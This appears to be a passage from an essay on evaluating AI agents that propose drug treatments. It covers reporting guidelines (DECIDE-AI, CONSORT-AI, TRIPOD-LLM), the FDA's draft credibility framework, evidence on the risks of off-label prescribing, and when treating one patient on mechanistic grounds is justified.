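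The DECIDE-AI guideline covers the stage between a silent run and a large trial, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, developed its 27 items with 151 experts from 18 countries. The items cover safety, small-scale benefit, how people use the system and preparation for a larger trial. The guideline concerns systems that support human decisions, so it fits an agent that suggests drug D better than one that orders it. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, two related guidelines cover the large trial, SPIRIT-AI for its protocol and CONSORT-AI for its report, which should include an analysis of the system's errors.

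Researchers often don't follow such checklists. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* checked 53 studies against the TRIPOD checklists, the predecessors of TRIPOD-LLM. On average, the studies met 34% of the requirements, and those that used machine learning met 28%. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out details of the model and the prompts. The tests of the models are often weak too. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 21 of 31 studies used invented or selected cases, and 14 judged answers only by whether they matched a guideline.

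The FDA framework has seven steps, in which a company defines the question, the model's role and the risk, then writes a plan to show that the model is credible, carries it out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The framework excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover the agent's original idea about drug D. It could cover a model that analysed patient records for a company seeking approval to sell D for kidney disease.

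The framework is still a draft. The comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*), and the FDA's list of new drug guidance for 2026 contained no final version as of 20 October. Even a final version would not be binding. Meanwhile, the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency have issued ten joint principles for using AI to generate evidence about medicines.

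*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had left the pace of its AI plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. Anyone looking for the final version may also need to search for "super intelligence", which the agency now uses instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

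### Doctors already prescribe on mechanistic grounds

Doctors may object that this asks more of an agent than anyone asks of them. In most countries they can legally prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a use the regulator has not approved, and they often do so because the mechanism makes sense. Most rare diseases have no approved treatment. A patient who will die within a year cannot wait for an emulated trial, a guideline panel and an impact study, and withholding treatment can also kill.

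Widespread off-label prescribing is a poor argument for lower standards, because the strength of the evidence seems to matter for safety. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21% of US office prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 adults in Quebec and found 12.5 harmful drug reactions per 10,000 person-months of treatment for approved uses, 13.2 for off-label uses with strong evidence and 21.7 for off-label uses without it. The study was observational and did not measure benefits, so some of the riskier prescriptions may have been worthwhile.

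Doctors can also do harm when they rely on a sound mechanism to treat a desperately ill patient. Recombinant factor VIIa helps blood to clot and was approved for certain patients with haemophilia. Doctors began giving it to other patients with severe bleeding, and by 2008 about 97% of its use in US hospitals was off-label, according to Logan and colleagues (2011). Yank and colleagues (2011) reviewed five of these uses and found no evidence that the drug reduced deaths. In 35 randomised trials pooled by Levi and colleagues (2010), 5.5% of people given the drug had arterial clots, compared with 3.2% of those given a placebo.

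The objection is much stronger when a single patient has a deadly disease and no established treatment. Suppose p is the probability that a proposed mechanism works in patients, g is the number of lives the drug would then save per 100 patients, and h is the number it would cost through side effects. The expected number of lives saved per 100 is

p × g − h.

If p is 10%, roughly the share of drug programmes that end in approval, and the drug would save 30 lives per 100 and cause one death, the result is 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. This favours treatment even though the mechanism is probably wrong. In a milder disease, where the drug would save two lives and cause one death, the result is 0.1 × 2 − 1 = −0.8. The calculation depends on knowing h, so searching for contraindications and interactions remains essential even when there is no time for the later checks. Under GRADE, a panel can also strongly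 recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient's life is in danger.

David Fajgenbaum, a US doctor, was such a patient. He had nearly died several times from Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, and the standard drug had failed. Tests on his samples suggested that the mTOR growth pathway was overactive. In 2014 he began taking sirolimus, an mTOR blocker that transplant patients had used for years. Fajgenbaum and colleagues (2019) reported that he and two other patients were in remission after 66, 19 and 19 months. Three successes without a comparison group cannot show how often the drug works, but he might have died waiting for better evidence.

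This argument does not extend to standing rules. A rule applies to many patients, including some who have other options, and once it becomes routine, recruiting patients for a trial is harder. Testing can also take months rather than years. The RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone reduced COVID-19 deaths about three months after enrolling its first patient. When doctors do treat one patient based on a mechanism, they should publish the outcome even if the drug fails. Otherwise, the next agent to search the literature will find only the successes.
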